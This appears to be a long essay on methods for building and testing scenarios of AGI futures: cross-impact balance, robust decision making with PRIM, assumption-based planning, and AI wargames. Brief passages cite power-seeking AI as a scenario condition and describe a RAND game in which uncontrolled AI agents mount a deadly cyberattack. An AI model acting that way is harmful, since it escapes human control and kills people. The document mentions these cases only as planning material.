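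The scenarios are more original in their details than in their arrangement. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, researchers discover that general ability has emerged from machines communicating with one another, an early version of the patchwork route to AGI. Accelerating Change combines corporate monopolies with fairly good safety standards, and its AI advances by learning from acting in a physical or simulated world. Emergence places the breakthrough in East or South Asia. Kilian and colleagues also defined three ways superintelligence could appear without anyone building it as a single system: from the internet as a whole, from millions of networked sensors and agents, or from narrow tools that gradually combine.

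A more standard analysis of the same dimensions would have judged whether each of the 981 pairs was possible and deleted every combination containing an impossible pair. Each full combination contains 91 pairs, one for each pair of dimensions. If the judges ruled out 5 per cent of pairs at random, the probability that a combination remained would be 0.95⁹¹, or about 0.9 per cent. That would leave about 140,000 futures, so a team with this many dimensions also needs a good way to choose among them.

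### Cross-impact balance

Two conditions can be compatible even if each makes the other less likely. A government can tightly regulate a popular technology, for instance, but the technology's popularity creates pressure to relax the rules. Cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, takes such pressures into account. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) lists reducing the subjectivity of expert judgement as one of the method's aims.

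Analysts choose factors, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or restricts each state of the other factors. Scores usually run from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). The matrix below uses invented scores for three AI factors with two states each. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| Influence of | AI advances | AI stalls | Widely used | Little used | Public trusts AI | Public resents AI |
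|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | | | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| AI stalls | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Widely used | +2 | −2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Little used | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Public trusts AI | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Public resents AI | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

The first row, for example, reflects a belief that better AI attracts users but worries the public. Within each factor the scores add up to zero, because anything that promotes one state holds back the other. Weimer-Jehle's *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) recommends balancing the scores this way, though the method works without it.

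To test a combination, analysts add up the three rows for its states. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state scores at least as high as any alternative. Take a future in which AI advances, people use it widely and the public resents it:

| Factor | Chosen state | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Advances: +2 − 1 = +1 | Stalls: −2 + 1 = −1 | Supported |
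| Use | Widely used: +2 − 1 = +1 | Little used: −2 + 1 = −1 | Supported |
| Public mood | Resents: +2 + 1 = +3 | Trusts: −2 − 1 = −3 | Supported |

This future passes. If the public trusts AI instead, the future fails:

| Factor | Chosen state | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Advances: +2 + 1 = +3 | Stalls: −2 − 1 = −3 | Supported |
| Use | Widely used: +2 + 1 = +3 | Little used: −2 − 1 = −3 | Supported |
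| Public mood | Trusts: −2 − 1 = −3 | Resents: +2 + 1 = +3 | Not supported |

Trust helps AI advance and spread, but in this matrix AI's progress and spread both reduce trust. Only one other of the eight combinations passes. In that one, AI stalls, few people use it, and the public trusts it well enough.

Larger matrices can rule out an even greater share of combinations. An example in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* has five factors with three states each, and only two of its 243 combinations are consistent. A computer can check them all, and a group at the University of Stuttgart maintains software for this (ZIRIUS, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*).

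Analysts can also start from an inconsistent future and repeatedly move its factors to their best-supported states until nothing changes or the same few futures keep recurring. The result can depend on whether the factors change one at a time or all at once. Suppose AI stalls, but people use it widely and trust it. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) changes one factor at a time, beginning with the one under most pressure. AI starts to advance, the public turns against it, and the process ends at the first consistent future. Standard cross-impact balance, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes it, changes all the factors at once. From the same starting point, it ends up alternating endlessly between stalled AI that many people use and advancing AI that few people use, with the public hostile in both. The matrix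 and the starting point are identical, so this cycle comes from the updating rule, and presenting it as a forecast of boom and bust would require separate evidence.

Cross-impact balance requires more judgement than morphological analysis because influence has a direction. Public trust may affect regulation much more than regulation affects trust, so analysts score each pair twice, once in each direction. For Kilian's 46 conditions, they would need 1,962 scores instead of 981.

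Cross-impact balance also excludes more combinations than morphological analysis, which is a drawback for anyone trying to widen the range. A combination that fails could still occur, since failure only means that something in it is under pressure to change. In the example, the combination of widely used, trusted and advancing AI fails, yet it might describe the first three years before the public mood turned, and a government could do a lot in that time. AGI may well bring a long run of such unstable periods. A team that cares about them can keep combinations that fail by only a point or two, or use morphological analysis for the first cut and cross-impact balance to study how the remaining combinations might change.

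### The climate panel's missing scenarios

In 2012, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler used cross-impact balance to test the influential emissions scenarios of the United Nations' climate panel. The panel had used the two-axis method, building its 40 scenarios around four storylines that differed in whether the world put growth or the environment first and whether it became more global or more regional.

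Schweizer and Kriegler scored how the elements of the storylines affect one another. They then generated a very large number of combinations, including ones the panel had never considered, and ranked them by consistency. They found that the panel's four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set under-represented futures in which the world develops by burning a great deal of carbon.

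The second finding matters more for AGI scenarios because readers rarely notice when a scenario is missing. The panel's six modelling teams did not help identify missing scenarios, since they all worked from the same four storylines. Ranking every combination gives a neglected future the same chance of being noticed as a well-known one.

A high rank doesn't make a future likely, though. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since 2012, and many climate researchers now consider the most coal-heavy futures improbable. Scenarios of those futures were still useful in 2012, when nobody could count on that fall in prices. Roponen, of Aalto University in Finland, notes that most cross-impact methods attach no probabilities to scenarios, which makes them hard to combine with risk analysis. A team with a consistent set of scenarios still has to decide how much weight to give each one, and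 may have no good way to do so.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the main AGI scenario sets. The second British edition would be a good one to test first. Experts could first score how its six uncertainties affect one another, without looking at its five stories, and then check which consistent combinations the stories miss.

### Choosing a few that differ

If a consistency check leaves hundreds or thousands of futures, someone has to choose the handful that people will read. Experts who vote on them, as in the first British exercise, tend to favour futures they already find interesting. In 2016 two research teams, led by Henrik Carlsen and Steven Lord, published methods that treat the choice as a mathematical problem. Lord's team wanted small sets that would stay diverse even if people disagreed about how different two futures were, and used its method in regional studies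 of food security and environmental change.

The simplest approach is to choose the set in which the two most similar scenarios are as far apart as possible. Suppose six scenarios remain, each scored from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, and a team has room for four. The distance between two scenarios is again the total difference between their scores.

| Future | Capability | Openness | Public trust |
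|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The team might first choose the set with the largest average distance, which is A, B, C and D, at about 7.7. But A and B are almost identical, as are C and D, so the team has effectively chosen two futures and described each twice. Capability and openness also rise together in this set, so it contains no closed, highly capable AI.

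Maximising the smallest distance between any two scenarios gives A, C, E and F. The average distance between them is slightly lower, at about 7.3, but the closest two are 6 apart instead of 1. The set now covers all four combinations of high and low capability and openness, including open but weak AI and closed but powerful AI.

Six futures give only 15 possible sets of four. Choosing five from the 210 combinations that remain after the Centre for Future Generations' published exclusions would mean comparing about 3.2 billion sets. A computer could do this, but it could not compare every set drawn from 140,000 remaining combinations. For pools that large, the team can start with any future and keep adding the one that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The smallest distance between any two futures in the resulting set is always at least half of the largest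 that any set of the same size could achieve. In the six-future example, a team starting from A would add C, then E and F in either order, which happens to be the best set.

This rule favors extreme futures. A moderate future is fairly close to all the others, so the rule rarely selects it, and the team may have to add one on purpose. The rule also tends to select the oddest futures that passed the consistency check, including any that the check should have removed. It therefore makes sense to recheck the doubtful pairs in the chosen futures before anyone spends months writing them up.

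Carlsen's team wanted scenarios that differ in ways that matter for a decision, so they selected futures both for diversity and for whether they expose a weakness in a proposed plan. They tried this approach on infrastructure in three African river basins.

### Mistaken vetoes and missing dimensions

A few wrong vetoes in the pair judgements can delete most of the coherent futures. A full combination of Kilian's dimensions contains 91 pairs, and a veto on any one of them deletes the whole combination. If the judges wrongly forbid one sound pair in every hundred, which is about ten bad vetoes in 981 judgements, a coherent future has a 0.99⁹¹, or 40 per cent, chance of surviving. Wrongly allowing an impossible pair does much less harm, because a reader can spot the contradiction later. A team that wants breadth should therefore leave doubtful pairs in. Ritchey's scheme has a grade for them,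 "possible but not optimal", between a good fit and an impossible one.

Independent errors would differ from one set of judges to the next, but shared beliefs would produce the same errors in every set. Kilian and colleagues found two groups of conditions whose ratings were strongly correlated. One contained fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance, power-seeking AI and arrival within 20 years. The other contained cooperation, strong governance, widely spread AI and a wait of more than 40 years. These groups may reflect real connections, but they may also reflect a tendency to put bad things with bad and good with good. Judges with that tendency could, without noticing that they had a choice, reject futures that mix the two groups, such as a fast takeoff under strong governance or a slow arms race that lasts for decades.

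The result of the three-factor example can depend heavily on one belief. Its judges assumed that widespread use makes people trust AI less, and scored this effect at −1. Other judges might think that people come to like what they use every day, as many did with mobile phones. If they changed the score to +2, and the matching score for resentment to −2, the two public moods would tie, and both the trusting and the resentful future would pass. At +3, only the trusting future would pass. The same procedure can therefore lead to the conclusion that popular, advancing AI must be resented, or that it must be trusted, and both results would look equally rigorous.

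Analysts can test for this by changing the scores at random, as *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* does, and seeing which futures depend on a single judgement. Because the changes start from the judges' own scores, the test works better for mild doubts than for a belief that everyone holds strongly. It would probably help more if separate groups, such as AI researchers, trade unionists and officials from countries without large AI companies, each filled in the matrix, and analysts kept any future that at least one group found consistent. Ritchey asks groups to write down the reason for each judgement as they make it, which lets outsiders challenge particular vetoes.

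Neither technique can add a dimension that nobody has listed. Kilian's 14 dimensions cover technology, competition and control in some detail, but none covers public opinion, jobs or whether people come to see AI systems as beings with interests. All 15 million combinations therefore leave those questions open, and many of the outcomes that writers on AGI have neglected depend on them. A dimension can also be missing values. Kilian's latest date is "greater than 40 years", which treats AGI in 2070 and no AGI ever as the same future. Ritchey's software requires every dimension to have at least one value that fits each value of the others, and he suggests adding "none of the above" where no listed value does. This leaves room for the missing futures, but someone still has to work out what they are.

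Once someone has thought of a new dimension, adding it takes little extra work. If Kilian and colleagues had added a fifteenth dimension with two values, such as whether most people accept or resent AI, the number of combinations would have doubled to about 30 million, but the judges would have had only 92 more pairs to consider.

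## Simulating thousands of futures to test decisions

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in their 2003 book, starts with the options a government is choosing between, whereas a list of consistent futures doesn't tell it which to choose. Analysts run each option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Those conditions become the scenarios, so analysts don't have to pick axes before seeing which uncertainties affect the choice. Someone has to write the model, though, while the consistency methods need only a table of judgements.

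### Models that cannot predict

The approach grew out of work for the US Army. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) notes that computer models work well for air flow and nuclear explosions but badly for wars and economies. He attributes this to testing, since engineers can check their models against experiments, while nobody can rerun a war to test a combat model. People who can't test a model tend to judge it by how much it includes, so they keep adding detail.

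He illustrates this with an invented story in which American military chiefs commission the ultimate combat simulation. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic results, and each repair risks new bugs. The project eventually collapses, and work on its successor begins immediately.

Bankes proposes exploratory modelling, in which each model run shows only what would follow if a certain set of assumptions were true. Analysts use many simple models and look for conclusions that hold in all the plausible ones. For example, if a policy pays for itself even under the least favourable assumptions, they don't need to settle which assumptions are right. The product is an argument that people can check for themselves. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work out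 an argument but doesn't make its conclusion more convincing. A journal published his case a year later as *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993).

### From a choice to a table of regrets

Robust decision making turns this idea into a loop:

1. List the uncertainties, the options, the relations that connect them to results, and the measures of success.
2. Choose many combinations of assumptions, spread across the plausible range.
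3. Run every option under every combination.
4. Calculate each option's regret, which is the gap between its result and the best result available in that future.
5. Find the conditions in which a promising option fails.
6. Revise the option, or add a new one, and run everything again.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this running the analysis backward, because analysts begin with plans and work towards the futures that matter to them. If *V*(*a*, *f*) is the value of option *a* in future *f*, its regret is

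*regret*(*a*, *f*) = max *V*(*b*, *f*) − *V*(*a*, *f*),

where the maximum covers every option *b* on the list, including *a* itself.

Suppose a government expects AI to displace office workers and has to decide when to build a retraining programme. All the numbers in this example are invented. Three things are uncertain:

- the number of workers who lose their jobs, *D*, which could be 1, 3 or 5 million;
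- the period over which they lose them, *T*, which could be 2, 4 or 8 years;
- the share of trainees who find work because of the programme, *S*, which could be 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

Each trainee who finds work is worth $10,000. Under a policy called Prepare, the government spends an extra $4 billion to have the programme open from the first day. Under Wait, it saves that money but needs two years to open the programme once jobs start to disappear, and anyone displaced before then gets no help. Job losses come at an even rate, so the results in billions of dollars are

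Prepare = 10*DS* − 4

Wait = 10*DS*(1 − 2/*T*).

Three uncertainties with three values each give 27 futures. Six of them show the pattern:

| Jobs lost | Period | Success rate | Prepare | Wait | Regret of Prepare | Regret of Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 years | 20% | −2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 million | 4 years | 40% | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 million | 8 years | 60% | 26 | 22.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
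| 5 million | 2 years | 20% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 million | 4 years | 60% | 26 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 million | 2 years | 60% | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Prepare is better in 15 of the 27 futures, Wait is better in 11, and they tie in one. The regrets are much less even than these counts, because Prepare never falls more than $3.5 billion short of the better policy, while Wait can fall $26 billion short.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

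A person can find where Wait fails by reading through 27 futures, but not by reading through ten thousand futures with a dozen uncertainties. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed scenario discovery to solve this problem. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes it as using algorithms to identify the conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

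Analysts first have to define failure. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy planners, gives the example of a cost more than 20 per cent above a baseline. In the retraining example, if Wait fails whenever its regret exceeds $7 billion, it fails in 5 of the 27 futures.

The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every case. The computer tries cutting a slice off each end of each uncertainty's range and keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining cases. It then repeats this with the smaller box, according to TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners. The method is called patient because the analyst lets it remove only a few cases at each step, which makes it less likely that one early cut will throw away something important.

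Two numbers describe the box at each step. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and density is the share of cases inside it that are failures:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all cases in the box.

Each slice in the retraining example is a third of the box or more, because each uncertainty has only three values, but the steps are the same:

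| Slice removed | Cases left | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 5 | 100% | 19% |
| 1 million jobs lost | 18 | 5 | 100% | 28% |
| 20% success rate | 12 | 5 | 100% | 42% |
| 8-year period | 8 | 5 | 100% | 63% |
| 4-year period | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% |

(The first two cuts tie with others that would do equally well.)

The box of eight cases contains every failure, along with three futures in which Wait does tolerably. The box of four contains only failures, but it misses one, in which 5 million people lose their jobs over four years and retraining works for 60 per cent of them. Which box is better depends on the government's priorities. A government that fears being caught unprepared would probably use the larger box, while one that wants a short, clear warning might prefer the smaller.

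In terms a minister can use, the smaller box means that waiting fails if at least 3 million people lose their jobs within two years and retraining works for at least 40 per cent of trainees. The second condition matters because a government loses very little by opening the programme late if retraining doesn't work. People usually worry that retraining won't work, so a team that wrote its scenarios by hand could easily have put ineffective retraining in the bad future and missed this condition.

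The losses from waiting depend on *DS*/*T*, so the boundary between success and failure is a curved surface, and no box with straight sides can follow it exactly. Another common algorithm, CART, divides the whole space into separate regions. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy. PRIM also needs many cases, which is a problem when the model is slow to run. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trains a fast statistical model to imitate the slow one and label extra cases, which cut the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average.

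Neither density nor the overall share of failures is a probability. The 19 per cent failure rate for Wait across the 27 futures depends on the values the analysts chose to test. If they had tested periods of two, three and four years, Wait would have failed in 8 of the 27, or 30 per cent, with no change in the world. The box is still useful because it shows what a forecaster should estimate. It is much better to ask how likely it is that 3 million people lose their jobs within two years than to ask when AGI will arrive.

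### Revising the plan

The box also suggests how to improve the policy. Wait fails because the programme takes two years to open, so the government might try a third policy, Standby. It spends $2 billion on a small permanent staff who can open the full programme within three months. Running the same 27 futures again gives:

| Policy | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −2 | 3.5 |
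| Wait | 0 | 26 |
| Standby | −0.25 | 1.75 |

The choice still depends on the rule for comparing policies. Under the max-min rule, a government picks the policy whose worst result is best. Here that is Wait, which helps nobody but can't lose money because it costs nothing extra. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which is about climate economics, says max-min decisions are often too conservative. Under the min-max regret rule, the government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is Standby. This rule seems better here because the government presumably wants to help displaced workers as well as avoid wasting money.

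Standby's advantage depends on the assumption that its staff can open the programme in three months, which is uncertain. If they needed a year, Standby's largest regret would rise to $13 billion and Prepare would be the better choice. The next round of the loop should therefore treat the opening time as a fourth uncertainty. Analysts who add a new option without testing its weak points can miss the risks it introduces.

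### Few applications to AI so far

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies robust decision making to AI policy. Sytsma, the RAND economist who compared a Tool World with an Agent World, explores thousands of possible futures to study how governments can manage automation so that the economy keeps growing without a sharp rise in wealth inequality. The study considers this problem in the context of competition between the United States and China, which could push AI through the economy before governments have a coherent policy. A policy that is robust for growth may be fragile for equality, and a single ranking of policies would hide that conflict.

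Published applications of this kind are scarce. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, calls computational exploratory modelling a blind spot in AI governance. Its author had not seen any examples, though Sytsma's study is one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise calls simulation one of the most underused tools in the field. Other work comes close to the method but doesn't use it. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, proposes a simulated society in which officials could try out a basic income or a data law and see who adapts and who resists. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses language models to extend lay people's ratings of scenarios and policies to many more cases. This produces more opinions about policies, but no equations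 connecting a policy to its results.

One reason for the shortage is that nobody has a credible equation for many of the effects people worry about. This is a bigger obstacle than the lack of an agreed model of what AI does to an economy or a state, since Lempert and colleagues designed the method for people who disagree about models. The LessWrong proposal gives the example of a crisis over Taiwan. China might blockade the island or invade it. The chip factories could be destroyed, captured intact or left idle because their staff stay at home. The American government might have stockpiled chips, and the Dutch government might agree to control exports of chip-making machines. A programmer could turn all of this into rules in a week, but most of the numbers would be guesses.

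The method also faces practical obstacles. According to the proposal, think tanks may not have the time to learn it. Plans that change in response to warning signs only work if people can see those signs, but governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret until it is too late to prepare.

### What existing AI models would allow

Some existing models could support a modest version of the method. The OECD's formula for task length is a simple case, in which only the first doubling time and *r*, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, can vary. Suppose AI starts at tasks of 16 hours, METR's estimate from May 2026. Three doublings would bring it to 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. The wait for that would be:

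| First doubling | Each doubling faster (*r* = 0.9) | Steady (*r* = 1) | Each doubling slower (*r* = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 21 months | 28 months |

A regulator that needs 18 months to prepare would be late in every case in the first row and on time in every case in the second. For this decision, the present pace matters more than whether progress is about to slow. Over ten doublings, the change in pace matters more. Ten doublings take about 14 years if the first takes four months and progress then slows, but less than four years if the first takes seven months and progress then speeds up. The uncertainty that matters most therefore depends on the decision, which is a good reason to start with the decision.

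The formula can show whether a plan will be ready in time, but not whether the plan would slow AI down, because it has no term for policy. If a government banned advanced chips, the calculated dates would stay the same. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general. A forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to show whether a particular action would change that chance. Adding a term for chips would solve the problem only if analysts knew how strongly progress depends on them, which experts dispute.

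Growth models are more promising for testing policies on taxes, retraining and benefits, since they already include wages, investment and output. But a few runs with runaway growth, which Sytsma's Agent World probably had, can dominate a calculation of regret. A policy that loses 1 per cent of an economy of 1,000 units has a regret of 10, while one that loses 5 per cent of an economy of 100 units has a regret of 5. Measuring regret as a share of the best result avoids this, but it treats a loss in a poor future as no worse than the same percentage loss in a rich one. Agent World is also safe by assumption, so any safety rule tested in it would appear to have economic costs but no benefits.

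### Many runs of one structure

A million runs can cover a narrow range of futures and still look thorough because there are so many of them. Analysts can change only the quantities in their equations, and Bankes warned that they tend to model in detail whatever they know how to model and ignore the rest. Jonas and colleagues criticise economists at the Threshold 2030 conference for this. The economists worked out how unemployment would rise as AI took over more tasks, but gave less attention to how the economy itself might be reorganised, for example if many people stopped looking for employers and ran tiny businesses with AI.

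The retraining example has the same weakness. Its 27 futures vary how well retraining works, but in all of them a trainee who finds a job adds to the number of people in work. Suppose AI has left a fixed number of jobs, so each successful trainee only takes a post that someone else would have filled. Retraining then achieves nothing in total, and no success rate between 20 and 60 per cent would have revealed it. Testing the policies in both models gives:

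| Policy | Largest regret, first model | Largest regret, fixed number of jobs | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Standby | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |

The standard reply to the objection is to run several models with different structures, and here that works fairly well. The models give different answers about whether retraining is worth anything, yet Standby has the lowest maximum regret across all of them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes using multiple models central to the approach. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* defines regret so that it works across models, as the welfare lost by acting on one model when another is true. But its example, a 2012 study by Iverson, varies the sensitivity of the climate, the damage from warming and the weight on the environment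 within a single climate-economy model, DICE-2007. Changing a model's parameters is much easier than building a second model, so even people who accept the reply may run only one.

For AGI, a reasonable minimum might be one model in which AI research speeds itself up, one in which chips, energy or data hold it back, and one in which political decisions determine how much AI anyone may use. Each would need its own equations, preferably from people who don't work together. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the core assumptions of influential takeoff models and compare the models' predictions with events, as happens with climate models. Under the LessWrong proposal, many think tanks would instead adapt one shared model. Its author admits that plans tested on the same model could all fail at once in a future the model leaves out, whereas the plans think tanks now make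 separately tend to fail in different circumstances.

Even several models may all leave out the same thing. Both retraining models measure success in money, so neither would show the problem in a country where everyone is paid but nobody has any influence. The second model exists only because someone doubted that retraining creates jobs. Running the first model more times would not have produced that doubt, though a computer can search its consequences in a fraction of a second.

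## Finding missing futures through games, outsiders and language models

Teams can look for what their models leave out by critiquing their own plans, playing games, asking people outside the field, or having a language model write hundreds of drafts. These methods are easier to run than to evaluate. It is rarely clear from published reports whether a workshop produced a future nobody had described or only a lively discussion of a familiar one.

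### What a plan takes for granted

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. RAND researchers developed it for the US Army as the Cold War ended and trends became a poor guide. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a major change.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break within the planning period.
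3. Define signposts, events that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, or to fail if that would be better.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

For the last step, they strongly recommend writing a fictional but plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. They suggest three to six such worlds for most purposes.

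The team found 23 assumptions in an Army plan, eight of them unstated. Four were vulnerable over the next 25 to 30 years, so the team sketched four worlds, and participants in a three-day workshop added detail. In one world, the United Nations relies on regional armies for peacekeeping, and the US Army loses most of its role abroad. Participants redesigned the Army around training and domestic work, and preferred this world to the present one. A team looking only for threats would probably have missed its appeal.

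The evidence that the method finds new futures comes mostly from its developers. Dewar writes in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, that a typical application uncovers one or two important assumptions that planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. The story is plausible, but no comparison shows whether another method would have caught the same assumption.

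### An example: getting to AGI first

Suppose a government gives its leading AI companies money, electricity and data so that they reach AGI a year before a rival country, and plans to use the lead to bargain for safety rules. This plan and the table below are original illustrations, but players in a RAND exercise disagreed about the first assumption when they had to respond to a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Predd and colleagues report that players who expected a first-mover advantage from AGI favoured a more aggressive response.

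| Assumption | World in which it fails | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Being first brings a lasting advantage | The rival copies the system within four months at a tenth of the cost | Cheap imitations follow each new model more quickly |
| Officials will know when AGI has arrived | Two companies claim to have it, and nobody in government can check | Outside evaluators lose access to the best models |
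| The companies will keep cooperating | The winning company negotiates with foreign governments on its own | A company signs its own security agreements abroad |
| Voters will keep paying | A party wins an election by promising to close the data centres | Local refusals of building permits spread |

The government could protect the first assumption by tightening security at the companies, which is a shaping action. It could hedge by opening talks with the rival before either side has a lead, and by spending some of the money on helping hospitals and firms use AI, whoever builds it.

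The last row leads to a public backlash. The election might come in the third year of a five-year programme. The new government stops the subsidies, but the companies already have the chips and find foreign investors. The rival suspects the halt is a trick and keeps racing. A way for foreign inspectors to confirm a halt would therefore be a useful hedge, but it would take years to set up.

A hedge can wait only if warning would come early enough to put it in place. If polls would give six months' warning of such an election and inspections take two years to arrange, the government has to start arranging them now. But Dewar and colleagues warn that a hedge can undermine a shaping action, as when backing away from a wild animal invites an attack. Similarly, a government that openly prepares to lose its lead may encourage its rival to go faster.

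Four vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. Dewar and colleagues advise examining each failure separately, with occasional exceptions, because the combinations soon overwhelm a planning team. One combination here seems worth examining, since voters may turn against the programme if its lead proves worthless.

The method also finds only futures that matter to the plan being examined. A Brazilian ministry that intended to rent foreign AI would have a different list. Outsiders may also see things in the same plan that the planners missed, so Dewar suggests showing them the list and admitting that it contains everything the planners could think of. A philosopher might notice that this plan depends on people regarding AGI as property, which its owner may copy, sell and switch off. None of the four rows covers that assumption, and its failure would lead to the disputes over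 digital minds.

### Games that create a path and games that start with a crisis

Researchers at several universities have worked on the game Intelligence Rising since 2018. Teams play governments such as the United States and China or companies such as Google and Tencent, and their moves determine how AI develops. In RAND's Infinite Potential games, players instead decide what to do about a crisis written in advance.

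| | Intelligence Rising | Infinite Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers supply | Actors, rules and a race towards advanced AI | A crisis in two instalments |
| Players | Usually four teams | 10 to 16 people |
| Length | Four to five hours | Two hours |
| Players produce | A sequence of moves and an ending | Advice, and a list of what they wish they had prepared |
| Games | 43 from September 2020 to July 2024 | Hundreds, by RAND's count |

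Short games reach more people, but they leave little time for a scenario to develop. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of the game Intelligence Rising, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts to shorten the game to less than about three hours don't work.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned three senior facilitators, who identified twelve recurring themes. In the games, companies usually sided with their home governments, and theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying it. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed progress but didn't stop it.

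The games therefore seem to have followed quite similar paths. Their endings probably varied more, since the facilitators describe swinging between optimism and pessimism about how things would turn out. But the facilitators were asked about *recurring* storylines, so their answers would naturally leave out the oddest games. The race was also part of the design, so its appearance in the results is weak evidence of how likely a race is.

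Some results do depart from the usual scenarios. Simultaneous arrival is quite different from *AI 2027*, where one company leads. The facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese "win", especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. Published scenarios seldom treat that outcome as tolerable, so the games may have widened the range of futures the facilitators consider.

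*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) varies much less by design. In its scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months ahead, and players are told to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise barely changed. Across four runs, players' advice depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help in containing it. Knowing that a government could not easily do both is valuable for preparation, but every group was still discussing the same future.

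Later games cover a wider range of scenarios. One RAND report on 26 games includes scenarios about energy in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and another covers 17 games with European players or settings. A third, also on 26 games, deals with economic disruption, and some games may appear in more than one report. In nearly every economic game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or benefits could respond. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers had given them an economic crisis. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then checked the result. A summary of common themes could easily omit a strange remark from a single game, so organisers should list such remarks separately.

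They could also measure whether more games are likely to produce anything new. Suppose they sort the endings of *n* games into types, and *f*₁ of those types have appeared exactly once. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance that the next game ends in an unseen type at roughly

*f*₁ / *n*.

If exactly six types have appeared only once in 40 games, the chance that the next game will produce a new type is 15 per cent. If only one has, the chance is 2.5 per cent, and the organisers would do better to change the roles or the rules. This estimate holds only if the next game resembles the earlier ones, so it can't be used to predict what a different kind of game would produce.

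### How much of the world to specify

A workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks offers some guidance on how much detail to give players. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which groups of four or five experts followed one invented technology. They proposed a useful AI capability, then played attackers trying to misuse it, and finally played officials who had to introduce it safely.

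Public debate had focused on AI that helps people design dangerous pathogens. The groups found that their proposed systems would be of little use for that. They worried instead about false alarms that could hide a real attack or destroy trust in the system. One proposed safeguard was to phone the laboratory to confirm an alarming result.

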